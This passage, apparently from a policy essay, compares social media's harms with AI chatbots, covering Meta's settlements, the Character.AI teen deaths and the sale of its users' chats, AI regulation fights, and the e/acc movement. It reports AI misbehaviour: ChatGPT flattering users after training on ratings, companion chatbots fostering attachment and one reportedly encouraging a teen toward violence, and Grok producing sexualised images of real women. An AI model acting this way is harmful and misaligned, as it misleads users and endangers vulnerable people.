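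Other cases ended before reaching a jury. The first school district due for trial, a small one in Kentucky, settled in May (Fortune, 2026). *Social media on trial* (Independent Tribune) reports that it will receive $27 million. A Florida teenager settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his claim against Meta days before trial (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*).

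The largest case began in Oakland on 18 August and lasted just over a week. Meta settled with 47 states for at least $12.2 billion, rising to $17.1 billion if its rivals agree to similar terms, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). The judge approved the deal the same day (Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). Meta will pay over ten years, so even the higher figure averages $1.7 billion a year. That is under 1% of its 2025 revenue, which was $201 billion according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026).

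The product changes may matter more than the money. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and a block between midnight and 6am, both of which only a parent can lift. Meta must also hide like counts from teenagers, bring in an independent auditor and offer a feed without personalised ranking, though teenagers will keep the ranked feed unless they choose to switch.

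These legal outcomes do not resolve the scientific dispute, because a settlement does not establish causation and the Los Angeles jury considered only one woman's case. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that the verdicts rest on a premise experts have repeatedly rejected. That criticism is fair when applied to claims that social media caused a national epidemic, but a product can seriously harm one heavy user even if its average effect is small.

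The trials produced useful evidence about how Meta works. Instagram's top data scientist told a Tennessee jury that the company wants teenagers to open the app more often, not to spend more time in it, though he admitted that their time had also been rising (Law360, *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*). A Meta safety executive testified that she could not "rule out" addiction but had seen evidence only of "problematic use" (Law360, *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*). Tennessee's case, which also ended in the settlement, drew heavily on internal documents (Hall, 2026, *Internal Meta documents were at the center of Tennessee's historic social media*).

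### Five parts of the pattern

Critics who warn against repeating social media's mistakes usually mean five things, and an AI product could share some of them without the others. Whether each one happened is a separate question from whether it made the harm worse.

| Part | Did it happen? | Did it add to the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid scale | Strong evidence | Good evidence in Myanmar, less elsewhere |
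| Engagement as the target | Strong evidence | Some evidence |
| Ignored warnings | Strong in Myanmar, disputed for teenagers | Good evidence, but no measure of how much |
| Weak liability | Strong evidence until 2026 | Plausible but untested |
| Late rules | Strong evidence | Plausible but untested |

Facebook's rapid growth did the most damage where the company knew least about what was happening. Sixty moderators might have been enough for a few hundred thousand users in Myanmar, but they could not cope with 18 million. In the United States, growth mainly made it hard for people to leave, because their friends had joined.

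Nobody seriously disputes that Facebook made engagement a target, since it published the general idea and its documents contain the weights. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified in Oakland that the company put usage ahead of users' well-being. Feed experiments support a link between ranking and hostility, but the students in Braghieri's study became more depressed without any ranking of what they saw.

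People with no obvious reason to exaggerate gave early, specific warnings about Myanmar. The evidence of harm to teenagers is less clear. Tennessee's attorney general told jurors that Meta's own research had revealed harm but that the public "warning never came" (Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*). Meta says it has worked for years to protect young users, and it has added separate accounts for teenagers with tighter limits on messages and content.

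Accelerationists can reasonably say that companies normally make progress by releasing a product, discovering its faults and fixing them. In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, Carozza and Nossel (2025), who sit on the Oversight Board that Meta created to review its decisions, agree that the large platforms have become better at removing incitement. But they also say it took scandals to make the companies take safety more seriously. In Myanmar, the improvement came after the army had driven out most of the Rohingya.

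Facebook was 22 years old when a jury first held it liable for harming a young user through its design. A company that expects to pay for damage has more reason to look for it, so earlier liability would probably have made Facebook more careful. It might also have made the company less willing to host ordinary arguments, and there is no way to test which effect would have been larger.

Most of the rules also came late. The European Union passed its Digital Services Act in 2022, Britain passed its Online Safety Act in 2023, and Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s took effect in December 2025. In August 2026 New Mexico's attorney general was still asking Congress to act, according to KUNM's *New Mexico Attorney General says Meta ruling should prompt action by lawmakers* (2026). But in 1998, six years before Facebook existed, Congress had restricted the collection of data from children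 under 13. Twenty-nine states later accused Meta of breaking that law (Bansal, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*, 2026). If they were right, the early law did little good while nobody enforced it.

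## Companion chatbots: Character.AI and the incentives of social media

The makers of today's chatbots had a chance to learn from Facebook's mistakes. In *Let’s Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (2024), data scientist Nathan Sanders and security expert Bruce Schneier feared that chatbot makers would repeat them. They named five features that made social media harmful and that AI shares: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopoly.

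Advertising and virality work as they did at Facebook, where the company gained by holding people's attention and publishers gained by provoking them. Falsehoods also go viral more easily because people are more likely to share them. A platform can charge advertisers more if it knows a lot about each user, so it collects as much personal data as it can. Users who leave give up their friends, photos and saved posts, which makes leaving hard and lets a company treat them badly. Once one company dominates, users have nowhere better to go, and the company can afford to lobby against laws it dislikes.

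In early 2024 much of this was still a prediction about AI. Companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends, partners or therapists, are a good test of it because their main function is to hold people's attention.

### Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google and founded Character.AI in 2021, and they opened its website to the public in September 2022. Anyone could create a "character" by describing its personality, then publish it for others to talk to. Users made video-game heroes, imitations of celebrities and "therapists". Conversations could continue for weeks or months, and the company stored every message, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

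In 2023 a funding round led by Andreessen's firm, a16z, valued Character.AI at $1 billion (Koebler, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, 2026). State officials later said it had more than 20 million monthly users (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Many were teenagers, and Futurism notes that the company always marketed the service as safe for users aged 13 and over.

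In November 2023 Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died by suicide after confiding in one of the characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had formed a romantic attachment to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, and other families later sued too. One Texas family said a chatbot had encouraged their 17-year-old son to consider killing his parents because they limited his screen time.

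Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept this argument at that early stage, and Garcia's case went ahead. On 29 October, 20 months after Setzer's death, the company announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations by 25 November and limit their time until then (Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots*, 2025). The company called these "extraordinary steps" and said they were more conservative than its peers' policies (Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, 2026).

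In January 2026 Character.AI settled with the families. The same week, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) sued the company and its founders for unfair and deceptive practices. Because the families' cases never reached a jury, no court has decided whether a chatbot caused either death. Teenagers may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress, but a product that keeps a suicidal child talking without bringing in anyone who could help can still be dangerous.

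### The bankruptcy and the chats

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). In a court declaration reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), Adams said the company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, while its revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

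The company then put its platform up for sale, along with users' chats. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The data included IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI gave to users it flagged. The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was formed one day before Character.AI selected it. It offered $10 million, and the proposed contract did not restrict how the bidder could use or share the data.

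Forty-two attorneys general objected, citing a privacy policy that read "we do not sell personal information" (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Chat Sale*, 2026). A "therapist" character had given consumer groups testing it an even stronger assurance, that anything they shared "stays just between you and me" (Jones, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, 2026).

The company replied that its policy already allowed the transfer. The Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman, but on 30 October the judge only encouraged the company to consider one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The judge did require Character.AI to reveal who was behind the bid, an investment firm called Octave Advisors (Dupré, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of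 Child Data*, 2026).

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company wrote that the platform would keep running, that adults' chats would move with it so they could keep using their accounts, and that the buyer would receive no accounts or data from users under 18. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. Together the two bids equal about 5% of the 2023 valuation. The court scheduled a hearing on both for 7 and 8 December.

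Excluding minors' accounts addresses the most serious objection, though perhaps not completely. The states had also objected to selling chats that adult users wrote as minors. The announcement mentions only "under-18 users", so the buyer may still receive the old chats of someone who was 15 in 2023 and is 18 now.

### Advertising and personal data

Character.AI introduced advertising in mid-2025, after years of losses. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. Both decisions fit the prediction that chatbot companies would come under pressure to sell advertising.

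Sanders and Schneier worried most about hidden advertising. If a chatbot recommends a brand of running shoe, the user cannot easily tell whether the brand paid for the mention. OpenAI, by contrast, labelled its first advertisements, placed them below ChatGPT's answers, and said they would not affect what it wrote. Users have to take that promise largely on trust, since they never see the answer they would have got without advertising.

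Companies are also collecting more personal data. Since April 2025 ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations when it answers. This saves users from explaining their allergies every time they ask for a recipe, but it also means the company holds a detailed record that they may have forgotten about. In December 2025 Meta began, in most countries, using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose which advertisements and posts they see, so someone who asks about hiking may then see advertisements for boots.

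A chat can reveal far more than a like or a click because people explain their reasons and fears in it. The Character.AI sale also shows that a company's data can outlast the company, a danger that has little to do with advertising. Users who trusted Character.AI's founders in 2023 could not have known who would own their chats in 2027.

### Training on approval

Developers can optimise chatbots for what users like, even though chatbots have no feed to rank. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly with that model. They can also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users.

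People often like to hear that they are right. Suppose developers score each answer out of ten for quality and add a bonus of *w* times the share of users who click thumbs-up. A user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 8 for quality and pleases 40% of users, while a flattering one scores 6 and pleases 70%. The honest answer wins if:

8 + 0.4*w* > 6 + 0.7*w*

This holds only while *w* is below about 6.7. With a larger bonus, training favours flattery, even though nobody at the company asked for it. The numbers are invented, but something similar happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when it released an update that made ChatGPT praise foolish ideas and agree with almost anything. OpenAI said it had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Some testers had sensed something was wrong, but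 the company released the update anyway, partly because users in a small trial liked it.

That trial could not have caught the problem, because the problem was that users liked the flattery. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than human advisers did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that relied on satisfaction ratings would therefore conclude that flattery had improved its product.

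OpenAI began withdrawing the update after three days. Accelerationists can fairly cite this as a success for the release-and-repair method, and it happened much faster than Facebook's changes to its angry emoji. But the flattery was so extreme that users mocked it online. A milder version might have lasted much longer, because people rarely complain about being flattered.

### Grok and engagement

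*Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, drew on former employees and internal documents. It reported that the pressure at xAI to hold users came from Musk, who in 2025 championed a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent conversing with Grok. Over the same months, xAI relaxed its rules on sexual material and released a flirtatious companion named Ani. Ani's written instructions were to act "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to expect the user's complete adoration. Other companions were instructed to revive a stalled conversation with a fun question or a story.

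These instructions are unusually direct evidence because the company wrote in plain English that it wanted users to form an emotional attachment. By contrast, outsiders have to infer the effect of Facebook's ranking from weights and experiments. The instructions do not show how many users became attached or what happened to them.

Musk has defended the companions by predicting that they will increase the birth rate, according to The New York Times' *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*. That would be an important benefit to someone who worries about falling populations, but a companion designed to be possessive seems unlikely to bring couples together.

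Private conversations do not go viral, but Grok is also connected to X. In December 2025 xAI let anyone with an X account edit pictures there, and users asked Grok to undress women in real photographs. Grok publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors.

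Siddiqui and colleagues also report that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images. For most of 2025 only two or three people worked on xAI's AI safety team. Daily downloads of Grok were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same part of December. No one can say how many of those downloads came from the images and how many from the publicity about them, but the company did not lose users over the scandal. Regulators in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations.

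### Lock-in and monopoly

A chatbot user can leave without losing touch with friends, so the trap that Bursztyn found among students on TikTok does not apply in the same way. People stay with a chatbot because it has stored details about them and they have become attached to it. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, some users complained that they had lost a friend, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. Switching is easier for people who use chatbots for practical tasks, and Anthropic lets users copy saved memories from a rival's chatbot into its own and export them again.

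The evidence for monopoly is even weaker. Companion apps earned $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as three years earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). That is an average of $50 million a month, and Character.AI made only about a tenth of that in its best month ever.

Character.AI's failure may still help the largest companies. Koebler argues that other AI firms have similar costs but can keep raising money or, like Google and Meta, cover their losses with advertising revenue. If so, the surviving firms will tend to be those with another source of income. Google had also paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its founders, so part of the company's value went to Google before the bankruptcy.

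### Loneliness

About a third of young people now say they have an AI companion. In 2026 Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. They found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, found a similar share in 11 countries, and most of those with a companion found it easier to confide in than some friends or relatives (Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*, 2026). Gallup ran its survey online, so it missed young people without internet access.

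Some surveys exaggerate how common this is. K-12 Dive reports that 42% of American students said "they or their friends" had used AI for mental health support, for company or to escape from real life. If only one student in ten had done so, and each student thought of themselves and five friends, about 47% would say yes (1 − 0.9⁶, assuming users are not clustered in groups of friends).

In Gallup's survey, young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who did not. Lonely people may be more likely to look for an artificial friend, so this does not show that AI made them lonely. Suppose 200 of 1,000 teenagers are lonely, and half of the lonely ones try a companion chatbot, compared with a quarter of the rest. A third of the users would then be lonely, compared with a seventh of the non-users, even if the chatbots had no effect on loneliness.

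| | Use a companion | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 100 | 100 |
| Not lonely | 200 | 600 |
| **Share who are lonely** | **33%** | **14%** |

Users are more than twice as likely to be lonely, although in this example the chatbots have not changed how anyone feels. Gallup also found that 93% of young people had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those with an AI companion must have human friends too.

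Researchers can avoid the problem with randomised trials, in which they assign participants at random to different activities. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that a short conversation with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as a conversation with another person. But someone who feels better after a chat could still see less of other people over the following months.

In 2025 researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week trial in which they randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot by text or voice and to discuss different topics. Those who used the chatbot most were lonelier and socialised less by the end. But participants chose how long to talk, so the trial does not show that heavier use caused these differences. It also had no group that went without a chatbot.

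*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did have such a comparison. It randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely relative to the one-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), and the gap was still there two weeks after people went back to AI. The 14-day group had also met more people in person and spent more time socialising.

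The participants used AI mainly for work and other practical tasks, so the trial does not test companion chatbots. They also knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers. But the result is worrying for a different reason, because these people were not seeking companionship from AI. Some said that without AI they had asked other people for help. If AI replaces that contact, a company could remove all flattery from its chatbot and still leave users a little more isolated, much as Facebook lowered students' well-being before it had engagement ranking.

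### Where the comparison is weaker

Chatbot conversations are private, so nobody can use one to rouse a crowd, as people used Facebook in Myanmar, though they can use chatbots to write public posts. But outsiders notice public posts much sooner than private messages, so parents may learn what a chatbot has been generating for their child only after something terrible has happened.

Subscriptions also change the incentive. Suppose a customer pays $10 a month and each hour of conversation costs the company five cents in computing. The company keeps $9 if the customer talks for 20 hours but only $5 if they talk for 100, so it makes more money when subscribers talk less. If it also sells advertising worth eight cents an hour, each extra hour earns it three cents. The incentive to keep people talking therefore gets stronger as advertising grows and computing gets cheaper, and both are happening.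 Even without advertising, a company has a reason to encourage attachment, because attached customers are less likely to cancel.

Most people also use general chatbots for purposes other than companionship. A study of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, cited by Zhao and colleagues, found that practical guidance, information and writing made up 77% of use. Only 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection. An accelerationist can reasonably say that judging AI by Character.AI is like judging the internet by its gambling sites. But ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so 1.9% would be nearly 50 million messages a day about relationships or personal reflection.

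The law has also moved faster. Garcia sued about two years after Character.AI opened to the public, whereas families didn't begin suing Meta in large numbers over its products' design until 2022, when Facebook was 18 years old. States have also passed laws on companion chatbots while the products are still new. This supports the accelerationist view that courts can correct a harmful product that no one had to approve beforehand. But the correction came after the children's deaths, and Character.AI would probably have failed anyway, because by its own account it had never found a way to cover its costs.

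### The link to e/acc

Neither product was an e/acc project in any obvious sense. Siddiqui and colleagues report that Musk's main motive was that Grok lagged far behind ChatGPT. Character.AI's founders sounded more like accelerationists. Dupré reports in a later Futurism article that they openly said users should work out for themselves what the service was for. That is close to the movement's belief that people discover a technology's value by using it, not by asking a regulator first, but many start-up founders believed this long before 2022.

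Andreessen is the most direct connection between effective accelerationism and Character.AI, because his firm led the 2023 investment in the company. That October, a month before Juliana Peralta died, he published his manifesto, which lists "trust and safety" among the enemies of progress. There is no evidence that he had any say in how the company protected children.

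## The attempt to stop US states from regulating AI

Critics often blame the harm from social media partly on governments that acted too late. A former Twitter and Meta official wrote in Fortune (2025) that the platforms had become too big and too essential by the time governments tried to regulate them, and that the world is about to repeat the mistake with AI. In the United States, this turned into a dispute about who may regulate AI. Since 2025, Republicans in Congress and President Trump have repeatedly tried to preempt, or override, state AI laws, although Congress has passed no general AI law.

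### Section 230

Congress legislated early for the internet, but mainly to protect companies. In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy screened its message boards. A rival that screened nothing had won a similar case in 1991, so a company was safer if it did not screen posts. In 1996 Congress removed this penalty for screening with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act.

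Under Section 230, courts may not treat a platform as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a Facebook user falsely writes that a restaurant poisoned its customers, the restaurant can sue the user but not Facebook. It could sue Facebook if a Facebook employee had written the post. The law also protects platforms that remove material in good faith.

Lawyers disagree about whether this protection covers text written by an AI. Section 230 applies only to information from another "information content provider", which it defines as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating the information. A chatbot composes new sentences, so its developer seems at least partly responsible for them. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said it does not cover such text, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023.

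The opposite argument is that a chatbot recombines what other people have written in answer to a user's request, much as a search engine shows extracts from web pages. This is more convincing when a chatbot repeats a newspaper's false sentence word for word than when it invents a crime and accuses a real person of it. Moses (2025) argues in *Beyond Section 230* that generative AI challenges the legal frameworks for platform liability, and that governments must not repeat the errors of the earlier internet. If courts extended Section 230 to chatbots, AI companies would start with the same protection that social media companies had.

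### Three missteps

In *On moving fast and breaking things.. again*, Philip Napoli and Suher Adi (2025) identify three missteps in the handling of social media that they think apply directly to generative AI: governments treated innovation as the principle that should guide policy, relied on companies to regulate themselves, and set up no dedicated regulator.

Meta's Oversight Board illustrates the limits of self-regulation. It can order Meta to restore or remove a particular post but can only recommend policy changes. The lack of a dedicated regulator matters because the Federal Trade Commission, which handles most complaints about American platforms, also polices unfair business practices in much of the rest of the economy.

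AI policy has repeated some of the missteps made with social media. In September 2026 leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord on model safety with Trump. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. But the alternatives might also have failed. A dedicated regulator for social media, for example, might have been slow, or too friendly with the companies it supervised.

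### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would hold American companies back while China caught up. Opponents, including 40 state attorneys general from both parties, objected that Congress offered no rules to replace the state laws it would suspend.

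Senators could pass the bill with a simple majority only if its provisions concerned the budget. Ted Cruz of Texas therefore turned the moratorium into a condition for receiving federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee then negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for her state's law against AI imitations of musicians, but she soon abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

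The opposition was less complete than the vote suggests. Even Cruz voted for removal, because once the compromise had collapsed, supporters gained nothing by losing in public. By November Republicans were proposing preemption again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), hoping to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress passed that bill in December with provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies use AI (Tech Policy Press, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but without the preemption clause.

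### The executive order and campaign money

Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. In it, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States that kept those laws could lose some broadband money under the order.

A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. A state law gives way only if it conflicts with the Constitution, an act of Congress or a rule that a federal agency had the authority to make. The privacy group EPIC has made this argument against every federal attempt to preempt state law since Trump's order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order did little to deter the states, which were regulating AI more six months later, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to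 block state AI regulations* (2026).

Meanwhile the industry had begun to spend heavily on elections. In August 2025 backers including Andreessen's firm, a16z, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future with more than $100 million. It is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The group wanted one national framework instead of many state laws. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's AI safety bill. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards.

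Democrats won control of both chambers in November 2026 and will take over in January. Smith points out in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, so the result is weak evidence of what voters think about preemption.

### What the states require

Three states have passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the laws' main requirements for large developers.

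| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

These laws are modest compared with drug or aircraft regulation, because a developer does not need permission to release a model. California may go further. In November 2026 it announced proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

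### Congress changes direction

The White House became more worried about AI in 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Until then, Bullock writes, the administration had dealt with AI risk mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws.

In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined federal duties for large developers with a three-year preemption of state laws (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Bullock considered it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its "sweeping preemption" would make it do more harm than good. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the preemption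 clause as focused on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The two descriptions are compatible, because the clause left many other state laws alone but threatened those aimed at the most dangerous models.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said in a story carried by ArcaMax that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Industry, civil society and labour groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

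Obernolte introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Its sponsors still wanted uniform national standards to avoid a "patchwork" of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In November, Trahan released a revised version that sets a federal floor, so states may add stricter rules.

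Two stronger bills followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to test advanced models and block dangerous ones.

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model.
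- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, whereas eighteen months earlier the House had voted to suspend state rules for a decade without replacing them. But none of the bills has passed, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill will also have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Londono hopes this will produce a narrow law that addresses the main concerns without holding back innovation.

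### How much of this was e/acc

Andreessen is again the clearest link between e/acc and the campaign against state AI laws, because his firm helped pay for it. The firm also invests in AI companies, so it would have a financial reason to oppose regulation whatever its partners thought of e/acc.

The other links between e/acc and the moratorium are mostly shared opinions. Republicans in Congress argued from competition with China and the cost of complying with many different laws, and neither argument depends on a theory about the universe. Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023 that e/acc has "no formal org whatsoever", and he recommended starting companies over "pressuring politicians". His followers may well have supported the moratorium, but that does not mean the movement produced it.

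Preemption also fits badly with the founders' wish for competition among governments, since a ban on state AI laws would reduce that competition. A supporter of preemption could answer that states are not running separate experiments, because a company trains one model for the whole country and has to satisfy the strictest state. This answer is good for rules about how developers build a model but weaker for rules about how they sell it, since a company can easily set a different age limit for users in Utah.

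### Avoiding one mistake by making another

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, rejects the lesson that critics draw from social media. Its *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?* argues that early regulation would not necessarily have produced a better internet, because people disagree about what a better internet is. Some want platforms to remove more controversial posts, and others want fewer removed. A ban on targeted advertising would protect privacy, but users might have to pay for a subscription.

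Most members of Congress say they want a federal privacy law, but they have argued for years over whether it should let individuals sue, require companies to get consent in advance, or override state laws. ITIF asks how legislators could have settled such questions 20 years ago, when they knew much less.

Laws can also backfire. ITIF mentions a measure against online sex trafficking that put sex workers in danger. The measure, which Congress passed in 2018, removed part of Section 230's protection from sites that facilitate prostitution, and several sites closed the sections that sex workers had used to find and screen clients. Three years later, government auditors found that prosecutors had used the law's new criminal offence only once.

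ITIF is right that legislators in 2005 could not have written good rules for a technology that barely existed. The EU had a similar problem more recently with its AI Act. The European Commission proposed the act in 2021, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that the EU then had to scramble to add provisions for generative AI.

But preventing some of the worst failures did not require foresight. People in Myanmar told Facebook what was happening years before the massacres, and hardly anyone would have opposed a rule requiring a company to employ enough people who can read its users' language. ITIF also concedes that the government acted too late on one important subject, writing that Congress "should have passed a national privacy law years ago".

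ITIF concludes that regulation should address specific harms that markets handle badly, and many of its opponents would agree. *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn from Social Media Regulation*, a 2025 position paper, recommends starting with specific concerns, such as young people's well-being and election integrity, and giving researchers access to evidence. Congress's long failure to agree is a reason to let the states act, because a ban on state laws would leave nobody able to address even a specific harm.

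### Central control of a complex system

The e/acc founders complain that regulators see only part of an economy, but their objection is broader. Their *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* argues that society is a chaotic system that nobody could control accurately, even with complete surveillance, because people can reason only with models simple enough to put into words.

Chaos has a precise meaning here. In a chaotic system, a small error in measurement grows exponentially:

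error at time *t* = initial error × e^(λ*t*)

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, sets how fast the error grows. If the error doubles every month, it grows from 1% to 64% in six months, and a longer forecast is useless.

The founders are right that detailed planning fails in such a system. But some rules, like bans on lead paint, do not depend on a forecast, and regulators can also respond to events as they happen. A thermostat keeps a room warm by reacting to the temperature, without any model of the weather. Regulators could similarly use incident reports to learn what has gone wrong with AI and respond. The California, New York and Illinois laws mainly require companies to disclose information, which reduces the ignorance that the founders complain about.

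Verdon told Fridman that the future is too chaotic for anyone to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. That chaos would be an equally good reason to doubt confident forecasts that faster development will turn out well.

The founders warned that corruption at the top of a hierarchy spreads to everything below. This is a better argument against preemption than against state laws, because if only the federal government could regulate AI and it made a serious mistake, no state could correct it.

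### A few firms that control what people see

Verdon draws his own lesson from social media. He told Fridman that whoever controls how information spreads can shape people's opinions, and that a company could do the same if its chatbot became people's main source of truth. One of his greatest fears is an alliance between such companies and the government, which he called a "government backed AI cartel". He therefore wants many competing developers, open-source models that anyone can use, and a "separation of AI and state".

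Verdon distrusts heavy regulation because of regulatory capture, but he thinks anyone who deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, so that customers will prefer reliable products. This would not work if courts extended Section 230 to chatbots, because developers would then escape much of the liability he relies on to make the market cautious.

The best evidence for his view of regulation comes from Europe's privacy law, the GDPR. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites. Within a week of the law taking effect in 2018, the sites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and the supplier market had become 17% more concentrated, because sites were more likely to drop small suppliers than Google.

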